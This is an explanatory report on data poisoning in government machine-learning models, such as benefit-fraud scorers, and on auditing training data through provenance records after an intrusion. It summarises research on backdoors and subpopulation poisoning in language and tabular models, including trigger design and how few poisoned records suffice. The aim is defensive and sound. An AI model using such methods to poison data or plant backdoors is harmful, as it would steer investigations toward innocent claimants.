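# Detecting tampered training data in government AI systems and auditing it after an intrusion

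## How records reach a government model and how they can be altered

A machine-learning model is a program that takes its rules from examples instead of from a programmer. Public bodies use such models to sort applications and claims, and the examples are often their own records of what people declared in past cases and what officials finally decided. The US National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and cyber-security agencies in the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom warned in *AI Data Security* (2025) that an attacker who can manipulate an AI system's training data can also manipulate its logic.

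Data poisoning means deliberately adding, altering or deleting training records to change what a model does. A training record is one row, document or image that the model learns from, along with any label it has.

### A model that scores benefit claims

The United Kingdom's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a fairly well documented model to score requests for Universal Credit advances for risk of fraud. Universal Credit is the country's main benefit for people of working age, and claimants can ask for an advance while they wait for their first payment. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, an official transparency record from December 2025, describes the model as a supervised binary classifier. "Binary" means that it sorts requests into two classes, high risk or not, and "supervised" means that every past request in its training data comes with the answer, called a label.

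During training, a program adjusts the model's internal numbers until its scores for past requests match the labels as closely as possible. Once deployed, the model estimates the probability of fraud for each live request. A staff member reviews the high-scoring requests and approves or declines them. DWP adds a randomly chosen control group to the cases under review and does not tell the reviewer that a model picked any of the cases.

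The labels come from this same process. The Guardian's *How the DWP is using AI to check benefit claims for fraud* (2023) shows the outcome of each review going back into the algorithm. DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), counts a referral as correct when the reviewer refuses payment. A "fraud" label based on such outcomes therefore records that an official refused to pay, which is weaker than proof of fraud. Such labels are also scarce. The department's most senior official, Sir Peter Schofield, told MPs in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (2025) that staff had rejected around 7,000 requests flagged by the model over three years, while the department paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25 alone. If a training set drew its fraud cases mainly from those refusals, a few hundred false cases would make up a noticeable share.

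Owners replace aging models by retraining, which means training a new model from the start, ordinarily on more recent records and, after an intrusion, on records judged clean. DWP retrains when performance drops significantly or when a fairness assessment finds disparities between groups. Each retraining can also let in altered records, because a model can learn from records changed since its last training only when it is retrained.

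### The route of one record

DWP withheld from the transparency record how it collects, cleans and stores the advances model's training data, citing the Freedom of Information Act. The data is easier to trace for Housing Benefit, which helps people on low incomes with their rent. Councils administer the benefit, and DWP scores its claims for risk too. DWP's *Housing Benefit speed of processing statistics* (2024) describes how the data reaches official statistics, and training data would probably pass through much the same people and organisations. Together with the systems and programs between them, they make up the data supply chain.

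When a pensioner applies to her council, for example, she supplies the facts, and an officer or an online form enters them in software that the council buys from one of several suppliers. Council staff with access to the case can write to the record, and the supplier's engineers who maintain the system usually can too.

Once a month the council copies its live, pending and recently closed claims into a file, the Single Housing Benefit Extract, and uploads it to a central system. The timetable in DWP's circular to councils, *Housing Benefit Award Accuracy Initiative for the financial year ending March 2026* (2025), lets a council make the copy seven days before sending it. During that time, anyone with edit access to the file can change the pensioner's record in it without changing the original in the council's benefit system. The central system then receives a record that doesn't match the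 council's, and the central version is used for training.

A DWP team joins the councils' files into one and replaces National Insurance numbers with encrypted markers. DWP analysts then link this file to the Customer Information System, the department's central database of personal details, and use that database to fill in missing dates of birth. The pensioner's record now has two sources, so anyone who can edit the central database can also alter the record. One wrong birth date in that database can spread to every dataset that uses it.

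Analysts then clean the data with code that removes duplicates and excludes claims that appear to have taken more than 365 days to process, since most of those are processing or software errors. Nobody edits the pensioner's record by hand at this stage, but anyone who can edit the code can change or drop thousands of records with one line, and the result will look like routine cleaning.

Council officers create the labels when they review claims. DWP is paying for 368,104 full case reviews in the year to March 2026, at £26.44 each. An officer checks the pensioner's circumstances, selects a code for the type of check from a drop-down menu, and enters the old and new weekly award. The next monthly extract sends the result to DWP. A model trained to predict which claims need correcting would take its label from these fields. The circular forbids councils to use the full case review code for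 any other kind of check, because this would corrupt the data, and councils that record their reviews badly may have to return money. After the March extract, DWP refreshes its data for two to three months to catch reviews that finish late, so old records change legitimately long after the claim. DWP also sends councils a risk score for every live claim each month.

The joined, cleaned and labelled dataset then sits in storage until training. Database administrators, analysts with editing rights and the service accounts used by automated programs can all write to it. An intruder who steals one of these accounts gets its permissions. At training, the engineers who write the code choose which records and columns to train the model on. They, or someone with their access, could also tamper with the finished model directly. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, treats this separately as model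 poisoning.

### Insertion, alteration, label change and deletion

Insertion adds a record that no real event produced, such as a claim by a person who does not exist. Alteration changes the content of a real record, such as the rent or the postcode, but not its label. A label change keeps the content but changes the label, for example by marking a claim as refused when the reviewer found it correct. Deletion removes a real record.

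NIST defines data poisoning as inserting or modifying training samples and does not mention deletion. In an administrative system, deletion should count too. If someone removes the cleared claims from one district, most of the remaining claims will be refused ones, and a model will learn that the district is risky. Every remaining record is true, so inspecting them one by one will not reveal the tampering.

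An attacker can poison training data while leaving every label correct, by making slight changes to the rest of the record. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning, describes such attacks for cases where experts assign or check every label. Most of that research concerns images, where a change can be too faint to see, so its results may not hold for rows of benefit data.

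Deceiving a model that is already in use is different from tampering with its training data. According to NIST, the identity-checking company ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts in the second half of 2020 to fool the face checks that US state workforce agencies relied on, including some that used masks and deepfakes. Those people wanted to get past the system and did not need to change it. However, a false claim that gets through can also damage the training data, because it becomes a past claim labeled "correct" and the model will learn from it at the next retraining. Such a claim is a bad record but not data poisoning, because the fraudster did not mean to damage the training data.

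### Honest error and drift

An officer who picks the wrong code by mistake and an intruder who sets the same code on purpose produce identical records. Evidence of intent has to come from outside the record, such as which account made the change, when it did so, and whether it changed thousands of other records. NSA lists unintentional errors and duplicates as separate risks, and a wrong label affects the people the model scores in much the same way whatever its cause.

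Drift is change in the data caused by change in the world. For example, Universal Credit has been replacing Housing Benefit for most people of working age, and DWP now describes the standard Housing Benefit caseload as consisting mainly of pensioners. A model trained before that change would be applied to a different population today, and might well be less accurate even if nobody had tampered with its data.

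NSA's rule of thumb for telling drift from poisoning is that slow, gradual change is more likely to be drift, while abrupt, dramatic change suggests an attack. The rule is weak in both directions. NSA's own list of causes of drift includes an upstream system switching from miles to kilometres, which happens overnight, and an intruder with write access for weeks has no reason to make all the changes on one day. An abrupt change is still a good reason to open an inquiry, but gradual change is not a good enough reason to skip one.

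### What the tampering is for

The crudest attacks aim to make a model so inaccurate overall that it is useless to its owner. At a benefits agency, staff would investigate referrals that come to nothing while fraudulent claims were paid. NIST notes that standard performance measures usually reveal such attacks, and that an attacker who simply changes labels may need to alter a large share of the records. DWP could check for this damage by comparing its advances model with the randomly selected control group. The department reports that the model is about three times as effective as random selection at finding fraud risk, and that advantage would shrink if the model were badly degraded.

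Harm to one group of people is much harder to see. Suppose a group makes up 2% of claims, and tampering raises the rate at which the model wrongly flags its members from 5% to 25%. The rate across all claims rises by only 0.4 percentage points (2% of 20), which ordinary variation can easily hide, but members of the group become five times as likely to face an unwarranted investigation. The attacker needs little knowledge of the model and only a small number of poisoned records, though the number grows with the size of the group. NIST calls attacks on chosen targets notoriously hard to defend against. The same technique can also make a favoured group's claims look safe.

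Uneven results are also common without tampering, which makes tampering harder to diagnose. In July 2025 DWP found that its advances model was more likely to refer non-UK nationals than UK nationals, although reviewers then rejected referred claims from both groups at an equivalent rate. For some age groups, the model made more referrals and a smaller proportion of them were correct. DWP concluded that the model needed to match actual fraud risks more closely and decided to retrain it. A year later, *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) reported that DWP had satisfied the IMA, the watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in the UK, that the model does not use nationality as a risk factor. The evidence is classified, so outsiders cannot check it. If the finding is right, a gap between groups can arise without an intruder and even when the characteristic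 is not in the data, presumably because other features of a claim correlate with it.

A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. In a benefits model, the trigger might be an odd but harmless combination of entries on the form. Claims that contain it get a low risk score whatever their other entries, and all other claims score as before. The attacker must influence the training data first and the live input later, so a backdoor suits someone who plans to submit claims. Ordinary accuracy tests will miss a backdoor unless the test cases contain the trigger. A large training set may offer little protection, since in one experiment 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models of different sizes.

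### When the public body buys a language model

An agency might use a language model, which is trained on very large amounts of text, to summarise letters or answer caseworkers' questions. The agency usually buys the model ready-made and never holds most of the training records. Many of those records come from the open web, where there is no fixed list of people who can write to a record. The NSA cites an industry analysis that found malicious editors could poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia in the copies that developers download.

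The agency may then fine-tune the model, continuing its training on a smaller set of the agency's own documents. That set has a supply chain much like that of the pensioner's record, and the agency can check it. The purchased model can still carry a backdoor, because NIST describes some that are designed to survive fine-tuning on clean data. Where a supplier does all the training, as Cinà and colleagues point out, the customer can test the model's accuracy but never learns what data went into it, and a dishonest supplier will make sure that the model passes. NSA advises buyers to ask for certification that the training data contained no known compromised data, though this would not rule out tampering that nobody has discovered.

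Many agencies also connect the model to a store of current documents, from which it retrieves passages to answer questions. Altering one of these documents changes the answers at once, without retraining. Correcting the document also corrects the answers, but a model that has already learned from an altered training record stays affected after the record is corrected.

### An invented agency

A hypothetical benefits agency holds 1,000,000 past claims, each labelled with a caseworker's decision. Of these, 600,000 come from its own case system, 300,000 from councils and 100,000 from a contractor that digitises paper files. The agency uses these claims to train a model that scores new ones for investigation.

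| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 March | The agency trains model A |
| 3 April | Earliest date on which an intruder could have written to the data |
| 31 May | The agency trains model B, which is now in service |
| 20 June | Staff find the intrusion |

The agency is fictional, but intrusions into government systems did occur in 2026. The agency's exposure window, the period in which the intruder could have written to the data, opens on 3 April and closes only when the agency has confirmed that the intruder is out. By 20 June the window has been open for 78 days. In that time, 90,000 records, 9% of the total, were added to the dataset or changed.

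Most of the 90,000 probably reflect ordinary work, such as new claims, late review outcomes and corrected birth dates. Any that changed only after 31 May could not have affected model B. Model A is three days older than the earliest possible access. If that access date is right, its training data cannot contain any of this intruder's changes, though it could still contain honest errors or earlier tampering. The count of 90,000 also leaves out deletions, because a deleted record is no longer there to count.

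## How many altered records it takes to change a model

Of the invented agency's million claims, 90,000 were added or changed during the period when an intruder could write to the data. Tampering with a very small fraction of those 90,000 could have been enough to change model B. The number needed depends on what the attacker wants the model to do and on how many honest records contradict the altered ones.

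### Why a few records can be enough

Training fits a model to all its records as closely as possible, so its score for a case ends up near the average label on similar cases. Suppose 10,000 past claims share an ordinary combination of entries, and caseworkers labelled 500 of them fraudulent. The model's fraud score for such a claim would be about 5%. If an intruder adds 40 false records with the same entries and the label "fraud", the score rises only to about 5.4%. Raising it to 50% would take about 9,000 false records.

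Now suppose the 40 false records share a combination of entries that appears in no honest claim, and the intruder labels them all "correct". Training minimises the sum of the errors on honest and false records. Because no honest record contradicts the false ones, the model can reduce its error on the false records without increasing its error on the honest ones. A later claim with the same combination will probably get a low score, whatever else it contains.

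Many models built from decision trees let the owner make this harder by setting the smallest number of records that a tree may treat as a separate group. With a minimum of 100, a tree cannot put the 40 false records in a group of their own. The model will then also miss genuine patterns that occur in fewer than 100 claims, and some real frauds may be that rare.

### Lowering accuracy in general

An attacker who wants the model to do worse on every kind of claim has to counteract the honest records for every kind. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues noted in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) that earlier attacks on overall accuracy assumed control of a fairly large part of the training data, such as 10% or 20%. For the agency, that would mean at least 100,000 claims, more than the number that changed during the exposure window. They said the same of backdoor attacks, but later experiments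 have planted backdoors using a far smaller share of the data.

*Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compares wrong labels with backdoors on tables of network traffic. The models it tests, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, read a set of labelled examples each time they make a prediction, so an attacker can poison those examples without retraining the model. With wrong labels on 5% of the examples, the two models still averaged 99.9% and 99.1% accuracy, and with 10% they averaged 99.6% and 99.2%. Backdoors placed in the same kind of examples worked at least 91.7% of the time, regardless of the trigger's position in the row, and accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed at 99.8% or more.

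The models were nearly perfect before the attack, so the classes in those tables were easy to tell apart. Benefit fraud is harder to recognise, and 10% wrong labels might do more damage there.

### The 250-document experiment

The clearest test of whether the number of poisoned records or their share of the training data matters used language models. The AI company Anthropic ran it with the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI.

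Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. They trained each model from scratch on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, so the largest learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

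To make each poisoned document, the researchers took up to 1,000 characters from the beginning of an ordinary document, then added a trigger phrase and 400 to 900 random tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 of these documents through the training text. They also trained the two smaller model sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text. They trained each combination three times from different random starting points, for a total of 72 models.

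The researchers then had the models continue 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and measured the perplexity (unpredictability) of the continuations. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant the text was noticeably broken. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough. Without the trigger, the models wrote coherently. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model, so a share about 22 times smaller had a similar effect.

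In a second experiment, the team resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from midway through its original training, using text in which 0.1% to 5% of the samples were poisoned. The trigger now made the model switch from English to German. The attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen and much less on how much clean text came between them.

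Fine-tuning is the stage a public body is more likely to control. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how well a given number of poisoned examples worked. An agency that fine-tunes a bought model on its own letters therefore can't rely on many genuine letters to cancel the effect of a few false ones.

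In the main experiment the models only had to produce gibberish, a simple behaviour to plant. Anthropic limits the finding to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complicated behaviour needs more documents. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, and the team measured the main results before the models had the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. That training can weaken a backdoor. The models also learned from running text, whereas a model that scores claims learns from rows with fixed columns. The experiment is good evidence that a large dataset does not by itself dilute poison, but the figure of 250 cannot be applied to a benefits model.

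### Backdoors in tables of records

Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data*, tested backdoors on public tables of loans, forest cover, particle physics and astronomy. In some rows, they set one to three columns to trigger values and changed the label to the class they wanted the model to predict. On the forest table, poisoning 37 rows, or 0.01% of the training data, was enough to backdoor TabNet, a neural network designed for tables. Its accuracy on clean rows stayed close to the 94% it reached without poisoning.

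The trigger in that comparison was a single value 10% beyond the normal range of its column. The researchers suggest that a model may learn such a value more easily because it appears only with the attacker's label. An online claim form should reject an impossible age or rent, but an intruder who writes directly to the database may bypass the form's checks.

The attack needed more altered rows when it used believable values. When the researchers set three columns to the lowest values found in the table, the attack succeeded almost every time with 0.4% of rows or fewer, except with one combination of model and table. When they used the most common value in each column, it needed up to 3%. Each of those values appears in many honest rows and only the combination is rare, so the model has to learn all three together. In a table of a million claims, 0.4% is 4,000 rows and 3% is 30,000.

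An attacker who leaves the labels alone also needs to alter more records. On the forest table, an attacker targeting TabNet needed 121 poisoned rows with correct labels to get about the same result as with 37 rows whose labels were changed.

Many organisations that work with tables use decision trees instead of neural networks. Pleiter and colleagues observe that financial firms often prefer them because people can follow how they reach a decision, which regulators require. XGBoost, a popular program of this kind, builds many small trees, each correcting errors left by earlier ones. Most of the attacks reached 100% success on it at very low poisoning rates. On the physics table, one attack reached 96% success with 1% of rows poisoned. On the forest table, the attack with correct labels never reached a high success rate.

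Three members of that team published a stronger attack in *CatBack* (Tajalli, Koffas and Picek, 2025), which calculates a trigger instead of using one chosen by hand. They used TabNet to work out which small changes across a row's columns would push it towards the class they wanted, made those changes in 1% of the rows, and trained XGBoost on the result. The attacker did not need to know that the victim would use XGBoost. The two success rates in the table below are for the two classes that the attacker might want.

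| Data | Rows | 1% of rows | Attack success | Accuracy without poison | Accuracy with poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 11,162 | 112 | 93.6% and 95.2% | 85.3% | 84.7% and 84.9% |
| Census income | 32,561 | 326 | 99.1% and 98.5% | 85.2% | 85.1% and 85.4% |
| Card fraud | 284,807 | 2,848 | 99.9% and 99.9% | 99.95% | 99.96% and 99.96% |

When 2% of the rows in the census table were poisoned, the older trigger built from believable values worked on XGBoost 18.6% of the time, compared with 99.5% for the calculated trigger. The number of records an attacker needs therefore depends a good deal on the trigger.

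The card-fraud result is the closest to a benefits agency's problem, but half of it is weak evidence that the attack worked. Tajalli and colleagues count a success whenever the model puts a row with the trigger in the attacker's chosen class. About 99.8% of the transactions were honest. If the researchers tested the trigger on a random selection of them, a model with no backdoor would also have put nearly all of them in the "honest" class. The result for the "fraud" class is stronger evidence, because the trigger made almost every transaction look fraudulent. An intruder could use that to direct investigations at innocent people if their claims contained the trigger.

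Work from 2026 has added less evidence about small numbers of altered records. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) planted a backdoor in a random forest, another method that combines many decision trees, using images of handwritten digits. The attack succeeded every time at poisoning rates of 5%, 10% and 20%, and accuracy fell by at most half a percentage point. Even a 5% rate would mean altering 50,000 claims in a million. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* reports no successful backdoor in XGBoost, but it trained XGBoost on clean data as a control, so the result is not evidence that XGBoost resists backdoors.

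The attacks on tables set the number of poisoned rows as a share of the table, so they do not show whether 112 rows that work in a table of 11,000 would also work in a table of a million. The language-model results suggest that they might, as long as honest rows do not contain the trigger. But a larger table is more likely to contain the trigger's combination of values by chance, in honest rows whose labels contradict the attacker's.

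### Changing the results for one small group

Unlike a backdoor, an attack on one group's results needs no trigger in the live claim. *Fragile Giants* (2024) calls this subpopulation poisoning and says it aims to make the model as inaccurate as possible on that group without affecting predictions for anyone else.

Jagielski and colleagues tested this in 2020 on a census table of 48,843 people, which they split into sets for training the model, preparing the attack and final testing. They trained a small neural network to predict whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. For the attack, they sorted people into 100 clusters with similar entries, copied rows from one cluster, gave them the wrong label and added them to the training data. The attacker could not see the original training data, only other rows from the same population.

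Adding two false rows for every member of the cluster raised the error rate in the worst-hit cluster by 66.7 percentage points. This took fewer than 100 false rows. The number is 48 in the paper's text, but the results table lists 48 as the size of the cluster, which would mean about 97 false rows. Across the five worst-hit clusters, the error rate rose by an average of 36.7 points. The researchers measured the effect on everyone else at half that poisoning rate and found an average rise of 1.4 points.

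These are the worst of 100 clusters, and clusters this small give noisy results. When the researchers chose groups by education, race and sex instead, the largest rise was 46.7 points with one false row per member and only 25 points with two. Still, the model's accuracy among Black women whose education ended with high school fell from 91.4% to 76.7%.

The paper also gives a proof of why small groups are exposed, assuming a model that decides separately for each group, using only that group's records. An attacker can then change a group's decision by adding enough false records to outnumber the honest ones. If the smallest group makes up a share *w* of *n* records, fewer than 2*wn* false ones are enough, with a probability of at least 1 − e^(−*wn*/2). For a group that accounts for about 50 of the agency's million claims, *wn* is about 50, so fewer than 100 false claims would change the model's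 decision, with a chance of failure below one in a billion.

Real models usually share some information between groups, which makes them harder to manipulate. In the experiments, no group fell to zero accuracy, even with two false rows per member. The proof also covers only automatic defences, and the researchers suggest that a carefully checked set of test cases from many groups might reveal the damage.

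Deleting records could have a similar effect, though Jagielski and colleagues tested only additions. Suppose caseworkers had cleared 45 of the 50 claims and found fraud in the other five. An intruder who deleted 41 of the cleared claims would leave five claims labeled as fraud and four labeled as cleared.

### What number an auditor should look for

An auditor should set the target as a count, tens or hundreds of altered records in a million, rather than as an error rate. An agency that tolerates errors in 0.1% of its claims would accept 1,000 wrong records in a million, several times what some of these attacks used. If 100 of the 90,000 new or changed claims were false (about one in 900), a random sample of ordinary size would probably contain none of them. An intruder who used common values as a trigger might have needed thousands of altered records, but an audit that can find 100 should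 find those too.

A sharp fall in overall accuracy from model A to model B would be a good reason to suspect the data, but unchanged accuracy is a poor reason to trust it. If model B were wrong about every claim from the group of 50 in a million, its overall accuracy would fall by no more than 0.005 percentage points. Where fraud is rare, accuracy is a poor measure even without an attack. On the card-fraud table, a model that classified every transaction as honest would be right 99.8% of the time.

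## Recording where each training record came from

An auditor looking for 100 false claims among 90,000 new or changed ones can usually narrow the search fastest by using provenance, the documented origin of a record and of every change made to it. The agency can use provenance to list every claim that someone changed through a stolen account in April, or every claim that came from one contractor. If it has no such documentation, all 90,000 claims are equally suspect, as are any older claims whose dates of change nobody recorded.

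### Provenance as a graph

In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, adopted *PROV-DM*, a general model for recording provenance (Moreau and Missier, 2013). The model describes provenance in terms of entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file or one version of a claim. An activity, such as a monthly import, takes place over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, organisation or program that bears some responsibility for what happened.

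The links between them form a graph. A record in the agency's dataset *was generated by* a monthly import, which *used* the council's file, and the import program *acted on behalf of* the agency's data team. These links lead from later things to earlier ones, so an auditor can follow them from a model back to a source, or in reverse from a source to everything it may have affected.

Because an entity has fixed aspects, changing a claim creates a new entity. In Moreau and Missier's example, a car driven from Boston to Cambridge can count as two entities, one in each city. If a database overwrites the old version of a claim, the auditor can't compare it with the new one. If each of the agency's 90,000 claims changed once, keeping the old versions would add at most 9% to the dataset.

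The model can also record the plan that an agent meant to follow, such as the approved version of the cleaning code. If the agency records both the plan and what the program did, an auditor can look for runs that departed from the plan. The model represents deletion with a link called invalidation. An agency that uses this link keeps an entry for each deleted claim, which would fill the gap in the count of 90,000.

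The standard requires an entry for the creation of an entity to include at least one of four things: an identifier, an activity, a time or some other attribute. A provenance record with no date or author can therefore comply, so an agency has to decide which fields to make compulsory.

### Following one council claim

The nine fields below are enough to trace most records. The example is an imaginary claim that a council sent to the invented agency, together with the claim's label. A snapshot is a complete copy of a dataset at a stated time.

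| Field | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Source identifier | Claim 4471 | Claim 4471 |
| Supplier | Council 12 | Council 12 |
| Time received | 2 March | 4 May (file of late results) |
| Time last changed | 2 March | 9 May |
| Changed by | Import program | Late-results program |
| Processing code | Import code, version 14 | Late-results code, version 6 |
| Labeller | Officer 88 at the council | Officer 31 at the council |
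| Snapshot | 31 March | 31 May |
| Models trained on it | Model A | Model B |
| *Label* | *Correct* | *Fraud* |

An auditor who traces the claim forward from the council finds that its first version went into the 31 March snapshot, which was used to train model A. The second version went into the 31 May snapshot, which was used to train model B. If the auditor concludes that the "fraud" label is false, then of the two models, only B is affected.

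The auditor traces model B back to the snapshot of 31 May, then to the second version of the claim, then to the update of 9 May. That update should have used the first version of the claim and the council's results file of 4 May, so the auditor opens the agency's stored copy of the file. If claim 4471 is missing from it, the new label has no source outside the agency, and somebody may have written it using the program's account. If the claim is there, the auditor goes to the council, which can ask Officer 31 whether she made that decision. The auditor can then run the same comparison for every label the program has changed since 3 April.

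The agency can trace claims to models by recording which versions each snapshot contains and which snapshot each model used, without writing model names on each of a million claims. It also needs a list of the records that the training code selected, because a claim can be in the snapshot and never reach the model. Moreau and Missier illustrate the general point with a painter who mixes some paint but leaves it off the canvas, so the painting does not derive from that paint even though the painter used it.

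### Where the trail breaks

Ordinary data processing destroys a lot of provenance information, most commonly when two datasets are joined. If a council claim takes its date of birth from a central database, as the pensioner's could, a single "supplier" field would name only the council, and an auditor who found a false date of birth would investigate the wrong organisation. The agency can avoid this by recording the source of each column that a join fills in.

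Changing some records can alter many others when a field is calculated from all of them. Suppose that each claim's record includes the refusal rate of its district, and that caseworkers refused 100 of the 2,000 claims in one district, or 5%. An intruder who changes another 100 labels to "refused" doubles the rate to 10% in all 2,000 records. The intruder edited only 100 of those records directly, so the provenance of the other 1,900 will show only that the usual program recalculated a column, unless it also lists the claims used in the calculation.

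Deduplication discards one of a record's sources. A council may send a claim electronically and the contractor may scan the same claim from paper, in which case the cleaning code keeps only one copy. If the rule is to keep the most recently changed copy, the code will keep the one an intruder edited and discard the unaltered original. The agency should keep the discarded copy's identifier and record which rule removed it.

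Changes made through spreadsheets are harder to trace. If an analyst exports 5,000 claims, corrects 40 by hand and loads the file back, the database lists the analyst as having changed all 5,000 on the day of the upload. It doesn't record which 40 she meant to change. If the agency keeps both the exported and returned files, an auditor can at least compare them.

An agency might use a program to generate synthetic records that resemble real ones, for example to add examples of a rare kind of fraud. These records can't be traced to a council or paper file. Each one derives from all the real records the program learned from, so a few poisoned claims could affect thousands of synthetic ones. The agency should mark them as synthetic and record the program's version and the snapshot it used. After an intrusion, throwing them all away and generating new ones from clean data is probably easier than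 inspecting them.

Some breaks in provenance happen before the data arrives. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, point out that a supplier can change its cleaning procedure, or the meaning of a field, without telling anyone downstream. The change passes unnoticed into the training data unless the buyer recorded the state of the source when the data arrived. They add that changing a routing rule or retry policy in the import software can alter which records reach the dataset, even if the source and the training code stay the same.

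### What each format offers an auditor

No single format in common use holds the whole graph. The simplest is written documentation such as a datasheet, which answers standard questions about why and how somebody collected the data, what it contains and how they cleaned it. Croissant puts much of this into a machine-readable file, along with descriptions of the data files and columns. Both help an auditor understand a dataset, but they describe it as a whole and would not normally mention claim 4471.

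Lineage tools record what processing programs do as they run, and OpenLineage is an open standard for these records. Each time a job runs, the software reports the job, the run, and its input and output datasets. An auditor could use these reports to find every dataset downstream of the late-results program within minutes. However, the standard tracks datasets and columns, not individual records, and the reports don't cover anything done outside the connected programs, such as in the analyst's spreadsheet.

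Versioned data stores keep the data itself. Cesarano and Monperrus describe two such systems, DVC and lakeFS, which preserve a dataset's state each time somebody saves a version, so a training run can reference the version it used. By comparing the versions of 31 March and 31 May, the agency could find every claim added, altered or deleted in between, but not the reason for any of the changes.

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components of a program. CISA, the US cyber-security agency, held in 2023 that SBOMs should cover AI models and their data, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026). The two main SBOM file formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, can both describe models and datasets. For SBOMs in general, Germany's federal cyber-security office, BSI (2025), sets SPDX 3.0.1 and CycloneDX 1.6 as the minimum versions.

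The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published the first G7 guidelines on what a bill of materials for AI should contain. They add to the general elements for software, which CISA and its partners updated two months later in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). The G7 guidelines list ten elements for each dataset, including a hash (a short fingerprint of the file), the software used to create and maintain the dataset, and its provenance. Provenance covers the contributing organisations, the collection method, the cleaning and labelling steps, and how any synthetic data was made.

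The list includes a version and a timestamp for each system and model, but not for datasets. A buyer with a complete bill of materials could therefore still be unable to tell whether the supplier assembled the data before or after a known break-in. The guidelines are also voluntary, and the working group warns that a bill of materials is not enough to secure the supply chain.

| Format | Source of the data | Program that changed it | Records that changed | Models trained on it |
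|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet or Croissant file | Yes | In outline | No | Rarely |
| OpenLineage | Within connected programs | Yes | No | If training is a connected job |
| DVC or lakeFS | If somebody notes it | If somebody notes it | Yes, by comparing versions | If the training run names the version |
| Bill of materials for AI | Yes | Lists the software | No | Yes |

An agency that can afford only one of these for its own claims should choose the versioned store, because it can write missing documentation later but cannot recreate a dataset it has overwritten. For a model bought from a supplier, a bill of materials is often the most the agency can get.

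Finding the models built from a dataset is still hard, even when the dataset is very prominent. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory found 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a collection of five billion captioned images that developers had used to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. The Observatory recommended that developers stop distributing models trained on the collection where feasible. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, nobody could automate this because no software linked the dataset to the models built from it.

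### The joint guidance of 2025 and 2026

The joint guidance that NSA and its partners issued in May 2025 is most specific about the database. It recommends that owners check a dataset as far as possible for malicious or inaccurate material, then sign it digitally, before taking it in. Owners should then keep the data in a store that only allows additions, where feasible, with a signed ledger of every change. Anyone who revises the data should sign the revision. NSA accepts that owners may need to delete old data that is no longer relevant.

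At each training run, the owner checks the database's certificate. If the check fails, NSA advises aborting the training and auditing the whole database for changes. NSA also treats missing metadata (information about the data, such as how it was collected) as a security risk in itself, and wants owners to check that the metadata is complete before training starts.

The invented agency might have passed that check on 31 May. If the intruder used the late-results program's account, the change to claim 4471 would have entered the ledger with a valid signature. The ledger would still have helped after 20 June, because it would have listed every change made through that account.

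The second set of guidance came out in March 2026. It began as an Australian publication in October 2025, and agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US joined the new edition. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) lists the changes, which include new sections on assessing supply chain integrity, revising risk management, testing model performance, and quarantining outside data.

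Quarantine means keeping external data on isolated systems until automated tests have found no malicious content or signs of poisoning. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* applies this to all externally sourced data, so the agency would hold each council's monthly file before importing it. The tests should catch a malformed or infected file, but they would probably miss a false claim that looks like any other claim.

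The 2026 text pays more attention than the 2025 text to the companies that supply the data. NCSC-NZ and its partners want organisations to identify their suppliers and subcontractors, require an AI bill of materials or equivalent documentation, and have an incident response plan for the AI supply chain. They say that tools for showing every change to a dataset since its creation are still being developed. Each organisation decides which measures to prioritise based on its own risk assessment, so an agency that adopts only some of them has not broken any rule.

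### What to ask of a supplier that will not show its data

Suppliers often have reasons for secrecy that a public buyer can't change. Cesarano and Monperrus mention licences that forbid disclosure, trade secrets in the training method, and fear that disclosure will create legal liability. The buyer can still ask for terms that allow a later audit. The two sets of guidance cover some of these terms and leave the wording to the buyer.

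An *origin statement* names the sources of the training data, the dates of collection, the companies that labelled it, the cleaning steps, any synthetic data and any earlier model that the product builds on. The G7 elements are a reasonable template once the missing dates are added. The supplier should write "unknown" where it does not know, as the G7 group advises for several items about models and systems. The buyer can then see where the risk lies, and an auditor is not left relying on a guess that could be misleading.

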